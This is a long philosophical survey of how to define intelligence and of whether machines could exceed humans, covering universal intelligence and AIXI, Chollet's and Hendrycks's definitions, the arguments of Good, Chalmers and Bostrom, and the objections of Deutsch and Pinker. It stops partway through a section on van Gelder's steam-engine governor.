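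De Toffoli and Duede give a good account of why understanding mattered in the past. A proof gives its reader a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Published proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and people usually explain why they can still be trusted by saying that someone could in principle spell out every step. That makes the fully spelled-out version look like the ideal. They think the large number of machine-made proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

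The Riemann proof shows that checking a proof can be very different from understanding it. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* gives its length as 17.4 million lines. Someone who checked a line a minute, eight hours a day, would finish in about a century. Much like Searle in his room, she would have followed every rule correctly but might still not know why the theorem is true. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

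However, a proof can show that a theorem is true without explaining why. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that many results depend on the Riemann hypothesis being true. Mathematicians can now use those results without assuming the hypothesis, even though nobody has explained why it is true. Calling the proof "empty" ignores this benefit. If we reserved the word "proof" for arguments that people understand, we would need another word for whatever establishes that a theorem is true.

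HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews in which mathematicians discussed the possibility of such a proof before it appeared. Tao gave the example of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians used computers to prove it by checking a huge number of cases, and there is still no conceptually clear proof. Daniel Litt distinguished a badly explained proof from one too complicated to read in a lifetime. He thought the second kind would make people more confident of something they already believed, but wouldn't change a mathematician's life much. This seems right, and it means that just knowing a result is true has limited value, particularly when nearly everyone expected it.

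An explanation can also come after the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had summarised its argument in half a page. This precedent is encouraging, but 49 pages are far easier to work through than 17.4 million lines.

De Toffoli and Duede's objection can be tested, unlike Searle's, which holds that a machine could pass every test and still understand nothing. We can test whether a proof gives people understanding, for example by seeing whether mathematicians who have studied it can solve related problems they couldn't solve before. Explaining mathematics to people is therefore another task at which machines might do worse or better than we do.

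## Defining an intelligent agent mathematically, 1995 to 2026

Judging whether machines exceed human intelligence requires a scale that applies to both. An IQ score only gives a person's position relative to other people, but *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed an absolute measure. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula. Understanding counts only insofar as it affects what an agent can do, so Searle's room would get the same score as a Chinese speaker if it behaved exactly like one.

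### The loop of agent and environment

An environment sends an agent an observation and a numerical reward. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they work on dogs and most machines, which can't understand a goal explained in words.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each cycle and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, that policy is right 18 per cent of the time, while an agent that keeps count of the heads will soon switch to guessing two and be right 81 per cent of the time.

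The measure also needs a rule for how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward, over all time, never exceeds 1.

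### Universal intelligence

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose rewards stay within the limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The weights are those of Solomonoff's prior, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the score.

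Legg and Hutter defend these weights by pointing out that ordinary intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple explanations. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it then gives 58, which would be marked wrong.

This example compares two agents in three environments. In the first, pressing the left of two buttons earns a reward. The other two are draughts and chess. One agent is a program built for board games, which presses the buttons at random. The other is a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned rewards. The complexity values are invented and much smaller than real ones would be.

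| Environment | K | Weight | Games program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Draughts | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the games program would average 0.77 and the learner 0.37. With the weights in the table, the games program scores 0.032 and the learner 0.056, because the buttons have 64 times the weight of draughts and 256 times the weight of chess.

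Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result. They argue that Deep Blue, the chess computer, has very low universal intelligence, lower than that of a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. If someone changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it, while Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

A machine exceeds humans on this measure if its Υ is higher than a person's. Nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that the score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite list of environments carries 99 per cent of the total weight. A job such as nursing or running a company takes a very long program to describe, so it gets very little weight.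 A machine could therefore outscore every human without being able to do any human's work.

Υ is also impossible to compute, because K is. A practical test would have to sample environments and replace K with something computable, such as Levin's version of complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already does this for puzzles in which people continue a series of letters. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and continues with g.

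### AIXI, term by term

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, since Hutter defined AIXI first and Legg and Hutter derived the measure from it. As Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, points out, the whole agent fits on one line. In cycle k it takes the action

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−l(q)).

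The line is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ 2^(−l(q)) adds up the weights of all programs q that would produce a particular history of observations and rewards, given AIXI's actions. The history includes everything that has happened so far and one possible future. l(q) is the length of the program in bits.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward in that future, from the present cycle k to the last cycle m.
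- Each of the other Σ signs adds up the possible observations and rewards in one cycle, because AIXI can't choose what the environment does.
- Each max picks the best action in a later cycle, because AIXI can choose what it does itself.
- argmax picks the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose one cycle is left and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 0.5 for pressing the left button and nothing for the right. The other is 12 bits long and gives nothing for the left button and 1 for the right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the right button 1 × 1 = 1, and AIXI presses the left. When more cycles remain, the same calculation also includes what AIXI would learn from each button and how it could use that knowledge later.

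AIXI is uncomputable because it needs the weights of all the programs that fit, and the halting problem means no general method can rule out every program that will never produce the right output. Levin's search could stop at the first answer that passed its test, but AIXI has no such test.

Some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated. A program can keep searching for shorter descriptions of a string, and the length of the shortest one it has found will eventually equal the string's Kolmogorov complexity, although nobody will know when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that the original AIXI can't be approximated even in this way. One reason is that two actions may be equally good. Either would do, but checking whether they are exactly equal may take forever. Another is that the usual definition of future reward over an infinite lifetime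 counts only the futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter fixed both problems by redefining future reward and accepting an action that is almost the best. A program can approximate this version, although again nobody will know how close it has come.

A version that a computer could run has to limit both the length and the running time of the programs it considers. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that first searches for proofs that programs of up to l bits never overestimate their rewards, and keeps only the programs with such a proof. Before each action, it runs each of these programs for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

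The agent takes about t × 2^l steps to choose each action, whereas Levin's search takes about that many only once. Levin's search needs 13 days to reach a 40-bit program, and this agent would need that long for every move. Hutter proves that the agent is at least as intelligent, in his sense, as any agent within the limits l and t that has such a proof. But the comparison is unequal, because Hutter's agent itself exceeds the time limit by a factor of 2^l.

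Approximations of AIXI that need less computation work on a small scale. Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. AIXI has therefore been a useful guide for designing learning programs, but these games provide little evidence about how far the approach can go.

### A measure that depends on the programming language

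Changing the universal machine, which in practice means changing the programming language, shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent when weighting environments, so a shift of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Suppose the two agents in the example are scored using a new language with a built-in instruction for chess, so that chess takes only 2 bits and each of the other environments takes one bit more than before. The games program now scores 0.24 and the learner 0.05, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

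Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible on some universal machine. They also showed that an AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible on a measure that uses another.

Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior:

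1. Pick any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button.
2. Describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
3. Choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets about 99 per cent of the weight.
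4. AIXI now expects at most about 0.01 from departing from the policy. If following the policy promises more than that, AIXI follows it.
5. While AIXI follows the policy, the hell environment and the normal one look exactly alike. AIXI therefore never gets any evidence against hell, and the weights stay as they are.

If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will also get only a third of the digits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin.

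Solomonoff's method of prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so evidence eventually corrects a bad prior, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. With an added rule that makes it explore, AIXI's average performance approaches the best possible from whatever situation it has ended up in. But it then has to try actions it has good reason to think are disastrous, and it may end up in a bad situation it can't leave.

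No one has managed to define a natural machine, so the objection that nobody would choose Leike and Hutter's machines is hard to make precise, though they agree that the machines are unnatural. We might require that programs for an ordinary machine need only a short translator to run on the new one. The dogmatic machine with the 99 per cent weight would pass this test, because it needs a translator of only seven bits. We could also require a short translator in the other direction, but then which machines pass would depend on which machine we count as ordinary.

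This result means that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a language, so its existence doesn't prove that all intelligent agents approach a single highest point. The result doesn't show that the languages people actually use would rank humans and machines very differently.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a "no free lunch" theorem, which showed that no search method does better than any other when results are averaged equally over all possible problems. Similar results hold for learning. Suppose that someone has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. If all sequences are equally likely, 0001 is exactly as likely as 0000, so either guess is right half the time, no matter how many zeros came before.

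Some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply, because they don't count every environment equally. They weight each one by 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. Under these weights, sequences are more likely to continue in simple ways, so a learner that looks for simple patterns has an advantage over one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter knew of no other theorem that limits how well computable agents can do, but they allowed that one might be found. If people then turned out to exceed the limit for feasible machines, this would show that something in us is not computable.

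The theorem does not apply to the simplicity prior because the prior is based on an assumption about the world. The success of science is a good reason to believe that the world has patterns worth learning, but a weaker reason to believe that those patterns are simple in any particular programming language.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, still use the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) to argue against definitions of intelligence that cover everything computable. They argue that an agent spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has practically none for each. This would be right if every task needed its own share, but tasks have parts in common, and a routine learned for one can shorten the search for another, as Schmidhuber's solver showed with its rows of 1s and 2s. Universal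 intelligence is also a matter of degree, so an agent doesn't have to do well at everything, and very complex environments hardly affect its score.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. By their definition, an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would be highly intelligent if it performed well. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had taken the opposite approach in "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (1995), where they asked which program would do best on a particular machine. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would get a higher expected score in the same environments. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so the score already accounts for the time the program spends thinking.

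Suppose a robot has ten seconds to decide on a move. One program finds a move worth 0.9 after 100 seconds, and another finds a move worth 0.6 after one second. The quick program is better on this machine because the slow one misses the deadline. On a machine twenty times faster, the slow program needs only five seconds and is the better choice.

Unlike AIXI, a bounded-optimal program can by definition run on its machine. Such a program is hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also proposed an easier standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, on hard enough problems and with a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. This resembles Levin's guarantee for his search, and like that guarantee it has little practical value if the factor is enormous.

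Bounded optimality is measured relative to the best program the hardware could run, so a pocket calculator may have a perfect program and still be far less capable than a person. Finding out whether a machine exceeds people requires comparing their scores in the same environments with the same deadlines. The machine might score higher because its hardware is faster, even if its program is mediocre. It might also score higher with no more computing power than a brain, because there is no reason to think evolution found the best program a brain could run, especially for work our ancestors never did.

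### Learning quickly, and matching an educated adult

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough practice data or build it in by hand. Roughly, a system scores well if it copes with situations unlike those it practised on, after little practice and with little built-in knowledge of the task. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after twenty games and the other after twenty thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

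By Chollet's definition, a machine exceeds humans if it learns new tasks with less practice and less built-in knowledge than people need. A chess program that beats the world champion after playing millions of games against itself doesn't meet this definition. A fair comparison is hard because a child is born with the results of evolution and a language model starts a new task with the results of its training. Chollet counts both advantages against the score, but nobody knows how to measure a child's inheritance in the same units as a model's training data. His puzzles reduce the problem by relying only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting.

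"A Definition of AGI", published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, says that AGI must match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues. The paper uses a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities and divides the score equally among ten areas, such as mathematics, visual processing and the storage of new memories.

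This definition is much easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's, and it shows where a system is weak. But the total can mislead, because a system with full marks in nine areas and none for storing new memories would score 90 per cent, while a person who couldn't store new memories could hardly hold down a job. Under this definition, a machine exceeds humans if it does better than an educated adult in every area. That is a much lower standard than Bostrom's superintelligence, which has to beat the best expert in each field. The scale also ends at 100 per cent, so it can't show how far above the adult a machine is.

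Brock looks at how a system works instead of how well it performs. He proposes that intelligence is a class of computations that rely on special principles, but insists that this is not a definition. He studies mechanisms because behaviour varies endlessly with circumstances, whereas the mechanism behind it is limited by the agent's physical make-up. He expects intelligence to combine several kinds of computation, some of them outside the brain. The retina, for example, processes images before they reach the rest of the nervous system, and springy joints can help control a robot's leg.

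Brock's approach handles the giant table of answers better than the others do. Most people wouldn't call the table intelligent, and he could exclude it because it computes in the wrong way, though he would first have to say what the right way is. But his proposal gives no scale, so "exceeding human intelligence" has no meaning within it yet. Sharing a brain's principles doesn't determine how capable a machine is, since it might use all of them and be less capable than a mouse, or use none and outperform humans.

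### Is any intelligence general?

In December 2025 LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said it is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general", because in principle they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

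Goldfeder and colleagues set out LeCun's side at greater length. They argue that evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that we don't notice what we can't do. Their main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He is the best that human adaptation has achieved at chess, yet it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They also doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are, they say, with finite time, memory and attention we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

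Much of this dispute comes from the difference between what is computable and what is feasible. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can learn with the resources it has, so both can be right. But "a tiny sliver" makes humans sound more limited than they are. Ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on those facts, a number with 309 digits. A person could learn hardly any of these rules. However, nearly all of them have no pattern and can only be stated by listing all 1,024 answers, so being bad at learning them is a minor limitation. If simple rules count for more, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure, the part people can learn matters far more than its share of the total suggests.

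Carlsen is a better example for LeCun, because chess has a lot of structure and people still play it much worse than machines. The example supports the claim that human performance is not a natural upper limit, but it doesn't show that people lack generality, since Carlsen can also learn to cook, drive and follow an argument about no free lunch theorems.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but reject his view that human intelligence should be the benchmark. They don't expect one system to have mastered everything at once. They think a system built to predict how proteins fold will do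 that better than one that also has to fold laundry, unless the second system contains specialised parts of its own.

That exception is a large concession. A system with specialised parts for proteins and laundry, and a reliable way of choosing between them, is general in the ordinary sense. The requirement to adapt to *any* task that humans can do is also as broad as most of the definitions Goldfeder and colleagues reject. Measuring learning speed requires a list of tasks to learn, so it is open to their own objection to measuring performance, which is that the list would be endless. They also don't say what makes a task useful, and the answer determines which tasks outside the human range belong on the list.

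Goldfeder and colleagues' definition makes exceeding humans part of the goal, and it requires more than Chollet's does. A machine that learned every human skill faster than people do, but stopped at the level of a competent person, would exceed humans in Chollet's sense. To meet Goldfeder and colleagues' definition, it would also have to become better than us at each skill, though it could start with none of them.

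## The case that machines can exceed human intelligence, from Good to Bostrom

Definitions of intelligence establish what would count as exceeding people, but they don't show that a machine can do it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and said they would then probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

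In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine built by people would be a better designer than they are. It could then design a machine better than any they could design, including itself. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

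This argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything, so it can't show that such a machine is possible. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, but nobody did. He was right about parallel processing, though. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do a great many operations in parallel, as the chips that run today's neural networks do.

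### Chalmers's premises

Academics mostly ignored Good's article, and for decades people discussed the idea mainly on internet forums and in popular books. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. He distinguished three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
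- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. A nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest might stop them.

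Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour). The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. He also mentions writing the whole program directly, which he doubts will succeed, and building a system that learns, which he thinks might work, but he gives no separate argument for either.

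Chalmers's argument doesn't require computationalism. If Penrose is right that the brain uses physical processes that no algorithm can match, engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. Searle's objection doesn't apply, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. The first premise would be hard to defend if a nonphysical mind moved the body and nobody could copy it, but Chalmers sees little evidence for that.

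The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks. Evolution shows that physics allows human intelligence, but if it took enormous luck, or a history too long to repeat, people might never be able to build it. Chalmers offers the argument only as a reasonable starting case. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

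### Which premise matters most

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence all the time, but it isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex wouldn't make our babies geniuses. Emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. A learning system is different, since its builders can improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer.

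So brain emulation best supports the first premise but gives the least support to the second. Chalmers replies that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method, for example by showing how thinking works. That is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument.

The second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because developers build their most capable systems by machine learning and have extended that method many times. The method could still stop working at about the human level, though Chalmers thinks this would be an odd coincidence. It would be less odd for a system that only imitates human writing, because such a system might well end up about as good as the writers. That reason doesn't apply to a system that trains against a test, as AlphaZero did by playing itself.

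Chalmers himself calls a different assumption the most crucial: his proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, and every later generation improves by another 10 per cent, intelligence rises a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

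In the second case, the third premise fails and there is no AI++, but every machine in the series is still more intelligent than the people who started it. The proportionality thesis therefore matters a great deal for how far machines could exceed people. Whether they could exceed people at all does not depend on the thesis, but mostly on finding an extendible method.

### Brains and computers compared

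*Superintelligence 5* argues that each of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks. For instance, a fast enough mind could spend its extra time designing a better mind.

His case that machines could take these forms depends largely on a comparison of hardware, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces from his 2014 book:

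| | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one element | about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Speed of signals | at most 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest volume that allows a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6 × 10^17 cubic metres |
| Number of elements | somewhat under 100 billion neurons | no limit until very high physical ones |

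Signal speed limits the size of a brain or computer whose parts must communicate quickly. In 10 milliseconds a nerve signal can travel 60 centimetres and back, so a brain whose parts must exchange signals within that time can be at most 60 centimetres across. Electronic signals travel faster, so an electronic system with the same time limit could be about 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

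Slow neurons also limit how many steps the brain can take one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can use not much more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by carrying out a huge number of steps at the same time, which works well for recognising a face but badly for long division.

Copying may matter more than any of the figures in the table. A copy of a program starts with everything the original has learned, while every child has to learn what earlier people found out. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that pool their memories every hour, so that each knows what the others have just learned. He notes that this would require a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations wouldn't have.

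Another advantage of machines is that they could have machinery specialized for new subjects. Seeing takes far more computation than geometry homework, but it feels easier because much of the brain is built for it. No part of the brain evolved for computer programming, but a machine built for it might program as easily as we see. This is perhaps the clearest example of what a quality superintelligence would be like.

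### A year of thought in nine hours

A year has about 8,766 hours. At a thousand times human speed, a year of uninterrupted thought would take

8,766 / 1,000 ≈ 8.8 hours.

A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would get through a working year of 2,000 hours in two hours, and a century of uninterrupted thought in about 37 days. If somebody took half a second to reply to it, the wait would seem longer than eight minutes. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's more extreme examples. An emulated brain running ten thousand times faster than ours could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times our speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

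*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why these speeds can't be taken directly from the table, where a processor's elements are ten million times faster than neurons. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires about 200 large matrix multiplications, one after another. On chips from the early 2020s, each multiplication took at least 100 microseconds if the chip was to run efficiently. That makes 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second. In the discussion below the article, one participant estimated this at 20 words a second, twenty times the speed of a person who types quickly.

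The same article estimates that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetical operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, a leading AI chip of that time, but uses 20 watts while the chip uses 700. An engineer replied that chips with a separate circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than the brain, though he estimated that they would need about 300,000 times as much silicon. Running a thousand times faster than the brain therefore seems physically possible, but using electronics would not be enough by itself to achieve it.

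Hardware speed is a poor guide to the speed of human thinking as well. Our senses take in about a billion bits a second, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, and calls the gap unexplained. So we should be careful about inferring how fast a machine would think from the speed of its hardware.

The figures also don't show that anyone can write the program. The thousandfold example assumes a machine that already thinks as well as a person.

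### Deutsch: people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think, but denies that they could understand anything that people can't. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He reasons by analogy with computers. Once a computer can run any program, it can be improved only in speed and memory. The same is true of a mind that can create any kind of explanation, and people can make up differences in both speed and memory by using computers.

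Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a cruder version of this argument, that people can think whatever machines can because both are equivalent to Turing machines. By that reasoning, an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation. But no such ant has existed, and its understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant.

Deutsch could reply that ants don't create explanations at all, so the comparison is unfair. That may be true, but people have the same practical limits as ants, only less severe. We can hold four or five things in mind at once, and we die within about a century. No person could find an explanation that takes ten thousand years to reach, or understand one that requires holding a thousand facts in mind at once.

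Computers help with this less than Deutsch suggests. They can calculate and store information, but the person using them still has to decide what to ask and take in the answers. If people can do this at only about 10 bits a second, they will slow down a machine that could have continued without them.

So even if Deutsch is right, machines could still exceed people by being faster and remembering more, by any amount. His argument rules out, at most, a superintelligence whose thoughts we couldn't follow even with unlimited time. Bostrom's quality superintelligence, by definition, needs only thoughts that we can't reach in practice.

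### Pinker: no single quantity

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks "superintelligence" doesn't refer to any single thing that a machine could have more of. He debated this in 2022 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published part of the exchange as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*.

Pinker agrees that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single number, called g, summarises this. But he compares g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but this correlation doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the rating. He adds that simple programs have beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits, since the 1970s, but that such abilities do nothing to cure cancer.

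He also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone would recognise them, but no single physiology gives its owner flight, X-ray vision and cold breath.

Aaronson replies that Pinker has moved from calling superintelligence incoherent to calling it physically impossible. Aaronson would call a machine superintelligent if its understanding was as far above John von Neumann's as von Neumann's was above an average person's, and he sees no physical reason why such a machine couldn't exist. He imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums, and asks how one invention could do all of that. It can because a universal machine can run a different program for each job.

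Pinker could answer that somebody still had to write each of those programs. He said that AI's successes came from engineering directed at particular problems. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because one language model can write software, work on proofs and hold a conversation.

He still seems right that intelligence is not a single quantity. Universal intelligence was a serious attempt to define one, but its rankings depend on the choice of programming language. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts another definition of intelligence, the power to steer the world towards one's preferences, divided by the resources used. This power has to hold across many domains, so someone still has to decide how much each domain counts.

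But a machine could exceed people even if intelligence isn't a single quantity. If it beat the top expert in every field, it wouldn't matter whether the abilities involved had anything in common. Chalmers restates his own argument in a similar way. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and other abilities that increase along with it. He finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would increase in this way than the ability to be happy.

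Pinker's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that a machine that succeeds in one field will succeed in the rest. It limits how many fields we should expect machines to exceed people in at any given time, but it doesn't rule out any particular field.

### Tasks with a ceiling

People already do some tasks as well as possible. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. On other tasks, people need computers to get close to the limit. Gwern gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns. By 2007 people using computers had found a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, so even a superintelligence could barely shorten it.

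Machines cannot exceed people on tasks that people already perform as well as possible, but there is no sign that people have reached that limit on most tasks. Magnus Carlsen, for example, plays chess far below the best possible level. Aaronson points out that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all constrained the size of the human brain, and that algebraic number theory did not help our ancestors survive. It would therefore be surprising if the human brain were the best possible one for mathematics.

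A small advantage can also matter more than it seems. After a century, savings that earn 6 per cent a year grow to about 2.6 times as much as the same savings at 5 per cent.

### Waiting for experiments

Another worry is that research is often held up by something other than thinking. Suppose a project takes three months of thought and nine months of waiting for cells to grow. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two hours, but the project would still take nine months.

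Machines that learn from data face a version of this. Pinker says that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. The cures don't exist yet, and someone has to find out by experiment what works.

Experiments can also become harder as a field develops. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the early experiments were fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable one required stacking two perfect sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, attaching wires in exact places and then destroying the surface underneath. More intelligence would help a machine plan this work, but would not by itself give it steadier equipment.

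The objection is weak in mathematics, which usually doesn't require waiting for experiments. In laboratory science, that wait does limit how fast machines could pull ahead of us, though they could run many experiments at once and choose them better. A five-year drug trial takes five years no matter who designs it, but a researcher who needs one such trial to find a treatment is better than one who needs four.

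## Whether living minds can be modelled at all, 1995 to 2026

Chalmers expected human-level AI partly because he thought people would eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. They would first have to describe what the brain does in a form a computer can use, and a number of philosophers and biologists doubt that this is possible. Most of them accept that brains obey the laws of physics, so their doubt doesn't rest on belief in an immaterial soul.

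### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder asked what cognition might be if it isn't computation. He suggested that minds are systems of quantities that change continuously and affect one another. His main example was the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Leine (2004), in *The Watt Governor*, describes the mechanism:

- The engine turns a spindle that carries two arms, each with a heavy ball at the end.
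- When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise.
- The rising arms close a valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down.

If the engine becomes too slow, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

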